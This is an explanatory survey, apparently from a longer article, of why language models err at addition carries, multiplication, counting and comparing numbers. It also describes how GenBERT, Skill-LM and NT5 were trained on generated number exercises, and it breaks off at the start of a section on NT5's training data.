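The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. You can also get Φ by adding the last two digits of each number, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100.

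Wen and colleagues suggest that a model estimates Φ with a small error and then rounds down. An error of 0.1 doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 1.96 it could push the estimate above 2 and produce a carry of 2 instead of 1. For the first digit of 4,999 + 5,001, Φ is exactly 1, while for 4,999 + 5,000 it is 0.9999. A model would need a very precise estimate to tell the two sums apart.

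They tested the idea with Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Mistakes clustered where Φ was close to a whole number and were rare in between. If the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

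where Q(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value exceeds z. The best fit was σ ≈ 0.05. At Φ = 1.96, this gives an error rate of about 21%, and at 1.51 practically zero. The curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, although the first and last digits of the answers followed a different pattern.

In one example, the model had to add 651507672825, 369229089834 and 294552136401. The correct answer is 1315288899060, but the model wrote 1315289000060. It went wrong at the seventh digit, where it carried a 1 as though the last six digits of the three numbers added up to a million. They add up to 899,060, so Φ is about 0.90.

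The estimates got worse with more numbers to add, as the fitted σ rose to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of almost 5% even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, so an error can occur in any column. Wen and colleagues also report that the estimates were less accurate for longer numbers, which would add to the effect of having more columns.

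Wen and colleagues found further support using two probes, one to read each column's total from the model's vectors and another to read Φ. The answer digit calculated from the two readings was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the second probe's reading with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the first probe's reading with the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Errors in the carry therefore caused more of the wrong digits, though errors in the column total also contributed. The error in Φ, which they call "noise", varies between problems but not between repeated attempts at the same sum, because the model always chose its most likely token.

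This account fits reasonably well with the idea that models use information from one column ahead. The next column gives the first decimal place of Φ, so an error of about 0.05 is roughly what you would expect from a model that used little information beyond that column.

### Multiplication errors

Multiplication involves many more carries than addition, and larger ones. When three numbers are added, Φ always stays below 3, but it reaches 17 in 99 × 99. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether the account of addition errors also applies to multiplication by giving five small open models 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four.

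It didn't work for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B. Errors did not cluster near whole values of Φ, and the fitted curve predicted the error rate worse than a flat line did. Accuracy was still generally lower for problems with more carries. But each digit of a product depends on several smaller products as well as the carries, and Bolton and colleagues think these effects are too entangled to produce a simple pattern.

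Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the answers right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Of 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, 92.7% were odd or even to match the correct digit. Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits match. For 47 × 83 = 3,901, a wrong answer would therefore be much more likely to be 3,921 than 3,911.

A carry that is off by one always changes whether a digit is odd or even, so it can't explain these mistakes. It may explain many of the errors further left, where 64% of wrong digits in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one.

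| Model | Wrong tens digits that match the correct one as odd or even | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Bolton and colleagues link the pattern to the periodic number code, in which one wave separates odd numbers from even ones. Qwen3.5-2B may still represent that wave when it has lost the exact digit. This is still a guess, because they didn't look inside the models. It would also have to explain why the pattern is much weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Llama and Gemma got so few answers right that they may have been guessing many of the digits. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger one yet showed the pattern less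 strongly.

### Why standard training gets stuck on multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers in reverse so the models could start with the units. A model trained the standard way got fewer than 1% of the answers completely right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but never learned the fourth through seventh digits, counting from the units. A model with 12 layers instead of two did no better.

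Those digits depend on many parts of the problem at once. Here is 12 × 34, starting with the units:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten products of single digits, four from its own column and six through the carries. Bai and colleagues found that the model first learned the easy digits at both ends of the answer, but never learned to combine the pairs of digits that determine the middle ones.

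The running sum in the table contains everything required for a column. Its last digit is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry. Bai and colleagues therefore had the model predict the running sum at each step as an extra training goal, known as an auxiliary loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (average squared error of the predicted running sums)

λ sets how much weight the extra goal gets. With this goal added, the two-layer model got 99% of the products right. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error depends on how far off a prediction is, but the experiment doesn't show whether this mattered or whether any hint about the running sum would have worked.

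A different method reached 100% accuracy. It first trained the model with the written steps, then removed some in each round until only the problem and the answer were left. By then, the model had learned to store the small products in its vectors for earlier tokens and retrieve them when needed.

Standard training doesn't always fail. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion adjustable values that levelled off at 95% accuracy after fine-tuning on multiplication. Its size and amount of training may both have contributed, so the result below 1% applies to Bai and colleagues' small models, not to Transformers in general.

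*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require a model to connect distant digits. On this view, the digits are far apart only because the numbers are written in a single line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 adjustable values is enough. This is a fair point about multiplication, but a language model receives its numbers as part of a line of text.

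## Why do models miscount and misjudge which number is larger?

Models also make mistakes in counting and in comparing numbers, though neither involves carrying or multiplying. Counting letters is a different problem from counting items. A model has to know which letters its tokens contain to count the r's in "strawberry", whereas counting the words in a list requires it to keep a running total.

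### Counting letters in a word

A tokeniser might cut "strawberry" into st, raw and berry. These tokens don't show the model how the word is spelled. As *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains, the model must have learned how many r's each token contains (here 0, 1 and 2) before it can add them up.

Tokens are therefore an obvious possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 89.5% of the time. Accuracy fell as the letter occurred more often (an average correlation of −0.31) and as the word got longer (−0.21), but it was almost unrelated to the number of tokens (−0.05). Tokens mattered more when the models had to give the position of a letter's first occurrence. The models got only 43.6% of those questions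 right, and did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked open models how many characters a string has. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could explain the drop. The benchmark also compared English with random strings of the same length, which took more tokens because they had about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English. Across the benchmark's tasks, 172 comparisons showed no significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. In those cases, long tokens that hide several letters seem to be a bigger problem than having many tokens.

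*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested letter counting by having models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common in the 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score about 33%. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to that. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

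Probes did much better, reading the letter count from the vector at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they had not trained on. Their accuracy dropped at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. In one small Qwen model, the final layer then raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30%. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it. This may overstate the models' ability, because each probe dealt with a single letter, while the model also had to identify which letter the question was about.

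*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots could answer the strawberry question by November 2025, but some still failed on variants such as a misspelling with an extra r. Its examples are screenshots from a few attempts, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence of how well a model counts letters in other words.

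### Counting items in a list

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked for the number of items. Some lists contained common English words, and others contained random strings that took about four times as many tokens per item. If extra tokens made counting harder, the random strings should have lowered accuracy, but all seven models did better on them. These are the results for four of the models:

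| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | a nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | one of a few mid-sized numbers |

Random strings may also be easier to keep apart because they look less alike than common words do. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy depends on the kind of item in the list, even though the counting task is the same.

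The preference for even numbers was sometimes extreme. In one set of lists, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11. With 11 items, once it had written the first "1", it gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" a probability of 0.111, so it would usually answer 12. The frequency of numbers in text may explain some of these habits, since *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) linked the counting accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to how common the correct number is. But Ait Hou and colleagues found that number frequencies in a sample of OLMo's training data did not account for the answers OLMo gave most often.

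When a model gave a wrong answer, a probe could still read the true count from the model's vectors 85% to 96% of the time. In a list of common words, the count is nearly the same as the number of tokens, so the probe may have read the model's signal for position instead. This is less likely given *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), which mixed the items to be counted with other items and found that models represent the count and the total length separately. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes the failure to how the count gets to the output.

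This doesn't make the mistakes easy to repair. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a small network in a late layer, they corrected 20% of Qwen 2.5 32B's wrong answers on odd-length lists but only 5.5% of Gemma's, even though both models tend to pick even numbers. In a wider test on Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

Newer models have largely mastered short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on sequences of up to 20 items. The model was right 78% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 96% with 4 billion and 100% with 9 billion.

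### Why long counts need written steps

Attention takes a weighted average, and an average doesn't reveal how many things went into it. The average of ten identical vectors is the same as the average of a thousand. A model can recover the number if one different token, such as a marker at the start of the text, is part of the average. Suppose the marker has the value 1, each item has the value 0, and all of them get equal weight. For n items the average is

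1 / (n + 1)

If a model stores a count of n items as 1/(n + 1), then 10 and 11 items become 0.0909 and 0.0833, while 100 and 101 items become 0.00990 and 0.00980, a gap almost 80 times smaller. Models store values with limited precision, so when counts are large enough, they can't tell neighbouring ones apart. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) found that counting accuracy fell rapidly as sequences got longer, and suggested that models make a rough estimate instead of counting.

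Another limit applies when a model has to count several kinds of token at once. If each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, the average of the token vectors keeps each token's share separate. Let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The average for the sequence a, b, a, c is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying it by the sequence length, 4, gives the counts: two a's, one b and one c.

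This method needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The standard T5 has 768 dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens, so the directions overlap and the counts interfere with one another. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (*When Can Transformers Count to n?*, 2024) showed that exact counting then requires internal weights so large that it becomes unstable and practically impossible to learn. Small Transformers that they trained from scratch did worse once the vocabulary size exceeded the number of dimensions.

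More layers can refine an estimate, but a model has a fixed number of them, while a list can be any length. Theory doesn't give the length at which a particular commercial model will fail, as Dai and Fan point out, so researchers have to measure it.

Writing a tally avoids these limits. When a model writes "1 apple, 2 pear, 3 plum", it runs through all its layers again for each new token. Each step requires only the last number and the next item, and the final number is the answer.

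Models don't always count systematically unless told to. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama to count between 10 and 100 letters or words, or to write that many. Some prompts told the models to keep track with numbers or marks, some allowed only silent counting, some forbade counting, and some gave no advice. The models did best when told to keep track. With no advice, none counted systematically, though the commercial models' wrong answers were usually fairly close. Counting a given list was harder than writing one of a given length, even with a written tally.

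Hou and colleagues also looked inside Llama 70B while it wrote lists and counted silently. Its vectors varied most along one direction, and their position along it closely tracked the number of steps so far, with a correlation above 0.83. The model may therefore keep an approximate internal count, although a signal for position in the text could produce the same pattern.

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to find up to ten records of cities and scores in passages of about 10,000 tokens, list them, and then give the total. Qwen3-8B got the whole list and the total right in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma-4-E4B did so in 229.

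Those records have names, so the model can tell which ones it has already listed. Dai and Fan took away the names by asking 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. They measured how long the row could get before each model was wrong at least half the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The limit also depended on the separator. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs.

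Dai and Fan could compare 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting length was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They explain this by saying that a model can write "37" but can't link it to a particular a, because all the a's look the same. A person could cross them off with a pencil. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models, however. Among six open models studied more closely, reasoning more than doubled the counting length of one and cut another's by 40%.

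### 9.11 and 9.9

A model that groups digits reads the end of 9.11 as the token 11, so it might compare 11 with 9 and judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, blames tokenisation for most of this weakness, but doesn't test the claim.

The rival explanation is that 9.11 often comes after 9.9 in writing. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a book follows section 9.9, and 11 September follows 9 September. A model could learn this order and apply it to decimals. Fu and colleagues found effects of context, and Reddy and colleagues found effects of full stops. Both findings fit this explanation, but neither study examined pairs like 9.11 and 9.9, so the support is indirect.

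If tokens cause the mistake, models that read numbers one digit at a time should rarely make it, because the first digits after the point are 1 and 9. If the training text causes it, those models should make it too, and describing the numbers as prices should help. Writing 9.90 instead of 9.9 wouldn't settle the question, because it changes the comparison to 90 against 11 and also makes the number look less like a date or a version. Both causes may well contribute.

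In Ni's tests, the leading models of 2026 still differed in how reliably they compared long decimals. The pair 9.11 and 9.9 is now a poor test because developers may have trained their models on it, as with "strawberry".

### Comparing quantities with units

To compare 1.5 km with 900 m, you would normally convert them to the same unit and see that 1,500 m is more than 900 m. In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models do something similar. They measured how far apart two quantities are on a logarithmic scale:

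margin = log(1.5) − log(900) + log(1,000) − log(1) ≈ 0.22

The first two terms compare the numbers and add up to −2.78, which favours 900 m. The last two compare the units and add up to +3, which favours 1.5 km. The total is +0.22, which is positive, so 1.5 km is larger.

The seven open models in the study, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. A rough estimate of overall size could produce the same pattern. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model would favour one quantity over the other. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close" means the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

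| What the formula used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

In a close comparison between different metric units, the larger unit always comes with the smaller number, so the two cues conflict. The last formula can do well there only if the model regularly gives more weight to one cue than the other. The model seems to combine separate rules of thumb for the number and the unit, like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic.

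The researchers then altered the parts of the models' vectors that represented the differences between the numbers and between the units. This steered the answers more reliably than altering the parts that represented each quantity's overall size. Changing overall size still worked better than chance, so the models may also do some unit conversion. The models all answered immediately, and a model that first writes "1.5 km = 1,500 m" might behave differently.

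### The 2021 tests of T5

Finding the smallest number in a list, or sorting the list, takes several comparisons. Pal and Baral (2021), in *Investigating Numeracy Learning Ability of a Text-to-Text Transfer Model*, trained three sizes of T5 on these tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for lists of five numbers, after training on numbers below 10,000. The figure before each slash is for numbers in the training range, and the figure after it is for numbers from 10,000 to 100,000.

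| Model | Minimum | Maximum | Sorting, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million parameters) | 43.5 / 30.4 | 36.0 / 27.0 | 1.0 / 0.1 |
| Base (220 million) | 86.9 / 53.8 | 83.1 / 43.4 | 51.1 / 12.7 |
| Large (770 million) | 93.7 / 71.8 | 94.9 / 76.4 | 87.4 / 43.2 |

Larger models did better, but all of them lost accuracy outside the training range. The small model never sorted ten numbers correctly. Common sorting errors included leaving a number out, repeating one and putting one in the wrong place.

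Training on a wider range seemed to help the large model with unfamiliar numbers. After training only on numbers below 100, it found the smallest of three numbers above that range 22.2% of the time. After training on numbers below 10,000, it did so 81.3% of the time. But the second test was also closer to the training, because its numbers were only one digit longer than the longest the model had seen, compared with up to three digits longer in the first test.

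Pal and Baral also had the models turn number words into digits. After training on numbers below 10,000, one model wrote "eight hundred fifty five thousand five hundred fifty seven" as 8557, shortening a six-digit number to four digits, the maximum length in its training data.

NT5, the small T5 with extra training on numbers, got 73% of these conversions right within the training range, compared with about 70% for the original. It was no better at finding the smallest or largest number, and its accuracy at sorting three numbers was 10% to 20% lower.

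## How did GenBERT add number skills with generated data?

GenBERT is a version of BERT that learned arithmetic from millions of exercises written by a program. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, wanted a model that could answer DROP questions and do its own sums. The best DROP models of the time left the sums to separate, specially designed parts. (NT5 later reused GenBERT's exercises.)

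### Models that leave the sums to a program

NAQANet, the first model built for DROP, set the pattern. It has a separate small network, or "head", for each kind of answer: two for phrases, one for counts and one for sums. Another small network estimates which head suits the question. The probability of an answer is then

p(answer) = sum over all heads of p(head) × p(answer from that head)

Suppose the correct answer is 3. The model gives the counting head a probability of 0.6, and that head gives 3 a probability of 0.5. The model gives the sum head the remaining 0.4, and that head gives a probability of 0.25 to sums that equal 3. The total probability of 3 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, which the model is trained to increase.

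DROP gives the answer to each question but not the method, so training rewards any method that produces the right number, even by accident. If the answer is 3 because a passage describes three field goals, a model could also get it by subtracting 9 from 12 if both numbers appear in the passage. *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) found that 36% of the answers its model could reach had more than one possible method. By the end of training, the model had nearly always converged on one method, though not necessarily the right one.

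NAQANet also chooses each number's sign separately, which can produce badly wrong answers. When asked how many more Chinese than European nationals live in Bangkok, it put a minus sign before 55,893, the number of Chinese nationals, gave no other number a sign, and answered −55,893. Andor and colleagues' model picks an operation together with its numbers, here Diff(55893, 48341), and a calculator returns 7,552.

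In *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019) kept the plus and minus signs but had their model, MTMSN, compare whole sums before choosing one. They also added a way to answer with several phrases and a head that subtracts a number from 100, for questions such as what percentage of people were not German. MTMSN reached an F1 of 72.8 on DROP's development set with the smaller of two BERT models and 80.5 with the larger. Without addition and subtraction, the smaller version's score fell to 51.3.

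Geva and colleagues objected that these designs are rigid. The models can't count past 9 or combine more than a few numbers, and adding anything new requires changing the design. Longer sums also make training harder because there are so many combinations to check. A passage with 20 numbers allows 760 signed sums of two numbers, 9,120 of three and 77,520 of four.

They also object that a calculator that runs after the network has finished can't help it answer questions like "Who threw 45 total yards for touchdowns?" The answer is a name, but the network has to add up each player's yards to choose it.

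The complaint about rigidity is only partly fair. Andor and colleagues added multiplication and division to their model and trained it on a few hundred school word problems, about half of which needed those operations. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 74.0%. The objection about the 45 yards is harder to answer because it concerns something a calculator at the end of the model can't do.

### Turning BERT into a model that writes numbers

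BERT can't write its own answers, so Geva and colleagues added a decoder like T5's. They reused BERT's weights in the decoder so that it also started out pretrained. A small extra layer after the encoder and another after the decoder let them produce different vectors.

GenBERT keeps the two heads that select phrases and replaces the heads for counts and sums with the decoder. It adds up the answer's probability over the two heads and the decoder, as NAQANet does with its own heads. The loss is the negative logarithm of that total, which Geva and colleagues call the model loss.

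To help with numbers, GenBERT also splits every number into single digits and shifts the position signals at random. BERT has room for 512 tokens, but a sum on its own might take up only 20, always at the start. The model could learn to calculate only there, whereas the numbers in a DROP passage can be anywhere. For a 20-token sum, GenBERT therefore adds the same random number, from 0 to 492, to every position.

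This model had an F1 of 49.3 when trained on DROP alone, about the same as NAQANet and about 20 points below the best models of similar size. DROP's roughly 77,000 training questions evidently aren't enough to learn arithmetic from.

### The generated exercises

The first set of exercises has almost no language in it. A program filled in six templates to make a million examples:

| Skill | Example | Answer |
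|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting | 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21 | −26025.14 |
| Largest, smallest or average | largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76) | 115.5 |
| Which item has the most or least | arg min(highish 137.1, sightliness 43.2) | sightliness |
| Earliest or latest date | oldest(June 04, 959; 01 May 959) | 01 May 959 |
| Time between dates | diff in days(05 April 112; June 01, 112) | 57 |
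| Percentages | percent not sunbird, where sunbird is 33.2% | 66.8 |

The whole numbers run from 0 to 20,000, and the program kept some out of the training data for testing. The odd words come from a general English word list.

The second set has 2.5 million questions about short generated passages. To write them, the program keeps a "world state", a record of who or what has how many of each thing. Every verb has a fixed effect on the record. If a king has 500 soldiers and a commander receives 200 of them, the program moves 200 from the king to the commander.

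Geva and colleagues took the 12 most common sentence patterns from a collection of school word problems and filled them with fewer than 100 words about history or American football. Each generated passage uses three to six patterns. The program tends to reuse names and objects from earlier sentences to keep the passage coherent.

In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there. Spain also has 77 Chinese families and 10,913 rebels, and further groups turn up in Russia. The record for families in Spain is then:

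| Polish | Japanese | Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,949 | 1,996 | 77 | 4,022 |

The program has 13 question patterns and works out the answers from the record. The answer to "How many Japanese families were in Spain?" is 1,996, which the passage states directly. "How many more Japanese families were there than Polish ones?" takes a subtraction, 1,996 − 1,949 = 47. So does "How many families in Spain were not Polish?", where the answer is 4,022 − 1,949 = 2,073. GenBERT is given only the passage, never the record, and for this last question it has to leave out the rebels and everyone in Russia.

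### The combined loss

Training on exercises like these could damage what BERT already knew about language. Geva and colleagues therefore mixed in BERT's original task of predicting masked words, and minimised

total loss = model loss on number exercises + model loss on text exercises + λ × masked-word loss

The masked-word loss is the average cross-entropy over the hidden tokens, and λ sets its weight. Geva and colleagues took the text for it from Wikipedia, using whole pages on subjects such as wars, sports seasons and demographics. From other pages, they used only the paragraphs with at least 15 numbers. GenBERT therefore continued to train on real prose similar to DROP's.

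### Results on DROP

GenBERT learned the exercises themselves, with over 96% accuracy on held-out examples. It failed to learn the number exercises when it used BERT's ordinary tokeniser instead of single digits. These are the F1 scores on DROP's development set after fine-tuning:

| Extra training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3 |
| Numbers, without masked words or random shifts | 65.4 |
| Numbers, without masked words | 67.2 |
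| Numbers | 68.2 |
| Text | 67.8 |
| Numbers and text | 72.3 |

Either set of exercises alone adds about 19 points, and including the other adds only about four more, so the two must teach many of the same skills. Both involve adding, subtracting and comparing. The random shifts and the masked words each account for one or two points.

With both sets, GenBERT matched the MTMSN of the same size overall. It did slightly better on answers that are a single phrase, scoring 74.5 to MTMSN's 71.3. Geva and colleagues suggest that some of those questions need a hidden calculation, like the one about the 45 yards, but they didn't test this separately. GenBERT has no way to list several phrases, and on questions with such answers it scored 24.2 to MTMSN's 53.4.

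In a sample of 100 GenBERT errors, 43 were on questions that either needed a skill the exercises didn't cover, such as sorting, or weren't numerical. In another 23, GenBERT's answer was nearly right. For example, it dropped a digit from 1130100 and wrote 110100.

Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021) point out in *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* that the generated passages closely resemble DROP, with the same two subjects, the same operations and numbers of similar size. The gain may therefore be smaller on other material. Their model picks an operation and has a program carry it out. When both models were trained on DROP alone, it got 51.0% of DROP's number answers right and GenBERT got 42.3%. Adding the generated exercises raised GenBERT's score to 75.2%, so the extra data made more difference than the design.

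### Word problems and unfamiliar numbers

Geva and colleagues also tested GenBERT on three sets of school word problems without training it on them. It got 22% to 28% right, compared with 1% to 2% when it hadn't been trained on the generated exercises. MTMSN got 28% to 33%. One set comes from the collection that supplied GenBERT's sentence patterns, but GenBERT did about as well on the other two.

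Every model failed completely on problems that required combining more than three numbers. GenBERT had practised sums of up to four numbers without any surrounding text, so the difficulty was probably in turning a problem's words into a sum.

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Have You Seen That Number?*, changed the quantities and amounts of money in DROP but kept the wording the same. GenBERT's F1 fell from 72.3 to 47.6 when they multiplied the numbers by 10, and to 45.1 when they multiplied by 100. It fell less when they added 10 (63.8) or 100 (59.7), but those two tests are doubtful because Kim and colleagues changed the answers in the same way as the numbers. That works for multiplication but not for addition. If 47 and 36 both go up by 10, their difference is still 11, but the changed answer would be 21.

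Models that use a program for arithmetic had the same trouble. Multiplying the numbers by 100 lowered NAQANet's score from 49.2 to 26.0. A program can calculate with large numbers as easily as small ones, so these models must have had difficulty choosing the right numbers. Writing each digit's place next to it, so that 2015 became 2 e 3 0 e 2 1 e 1 5 e 0, brought GenBERT's score back up to 64.0.

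### Does number training damage language skills?

A model trained on something new can get worse at what it was trained on before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 2019, Andor and colleagues trained their model on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, and then on DROP, and its CoQA score fell from 82.5 to 52.2. Training on both at once kept the CoQA score at 82.2.

Geva and colleagues checked for forgetting with SQuAD, where BERT gave exactly the right answer 81.1% of the time. GenBERT scored 81.3%. A version trained on number exercises without the masked words scored 78.1%, and adding the masked words raised the score to 80.7%.

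Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, argue that SQuAD is too narrow a check because forgetting affects some tasks far more than others. A model that practises answering questions may keep that skill while losing others. They used GLUE, a set of nine language tests. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, which is based on SQuAD, it matches questions with text that answers them. RTE is a smaller test similar to MNLI.

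| Model | CoLA | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 83.9% | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| BERT after training on sums alone | 0.08 | 32.7% | 50.5% | 47.3% |
| GenBERT | 0.54 | 83.0% | 90.8% | 67.9% |
| Skill-LM | 0.58 | 84.1% | 91.5% | 65.7% |

The second row shows that BERT's scores collapsed after it was trained only on sums, with MNLI and QNLI no better than guessing. GenBERT lost very little. Its clearest drop was in judging grammar, while its QNLI score held up. Sharma and colleagues would expect this pattern, which testing on SQuAD would not reveal. But the drop is small, and the GenBERT figures are averages of only two runs.

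More recent evidence also favours mixing in language. Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained a 250-million-parameter relative of T5 on algebra, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels, which is different from no longer understanding the sentences. When 6.2% of the training examples came from MNLI, MNLI accuracy was 83.8%, and the algebra score was 11.7%, close to the 12.0% from training on algebra alone. Reynolds ran each setting only once. The added examples were of the same kind as the test, so the result is weak evidence about other language skills.

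### Skill-LM

Sharma and colleagues' own remedy, Skill-LM, needs no extra text. It trains BERT on 41,250 sums, a quarter of GenBERT's addition and subtraction exercises, and adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. One grows with the distance between the model's number and the correct one. The other, elastic weight consolidation, holds back changes to the values that matter most for language:

penalty = sum over all values of ½ × F × (new value − old value)²

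F measures how strongly a value affects BERT's predictions on ordinary text. If F is 10, changing the value by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05, but if F is 0.1, the same change adds only 0.0005. Training can therefore change the less important values almost freely.

On most of the GLUE tests, Skill-LM's scores were slightly closer to BERT's than GenBERT's were. The researchers also compared the models on sums with larger numbers than either had trained on. Their labels for the ranges are inconsistent, but the examples suggest the first range beyond the training data is about 20,000 to 100,000.

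| Model | Familiar range | First range above it | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT | 100% | 1.32% | 0.06% | 0% |
| BERT trained on the 41,250 sums | 96.63% | 7.20% | 0.12% | 0% |
| The same, with the distance term | 95.67% | 9.66% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Skill-LM (both terms) | 98.01% | 19.44% | 0.12% | 0% |

For 81412.92 − 96407.57, GenBERT answered −994.65, leaving out the first two digits of the correct answer, −14994.65.

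The distance term added only about 2.5 points, though Sharma and colleagues give it much of the credit for Skill-LM's lead. The penalty meant to protect the model's language skills added almost 10, perhaps because it kept the model from fitting the training sums too closely. Neither term helped with even larger numbers. Skill-LM also practised only on bare sums and wasn't tested on DROP, so there is no evidence that it can find the right numbers in a passage.

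## How does NT5 train an unmodified T5 to reason with numbers?

NT5 is the smallest standard version of T5, trained further in stages on GenBERT's exercises, SQuAD and DROP. GenBERT also calculates answers itself, but Geva and colleagues had to change BERT's design to make that possible. T5 can already write any answer as text, so Yang and colleagues kept its design unchanged. They argue that a model can do well on DROP without a separate arithmetic module.

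This model, T5-Small, has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, each with eight attention heads (separate sets of attention weights), according to *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022). With 60 million parameters, it is a little over half the size of GenBERT. Yang and colleagues count 110 million parameters in GenBERT's encoder alone, but its decoder reuses the same weights and adds few of its own.

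### What NT5 trained on

The training material came from five sources:

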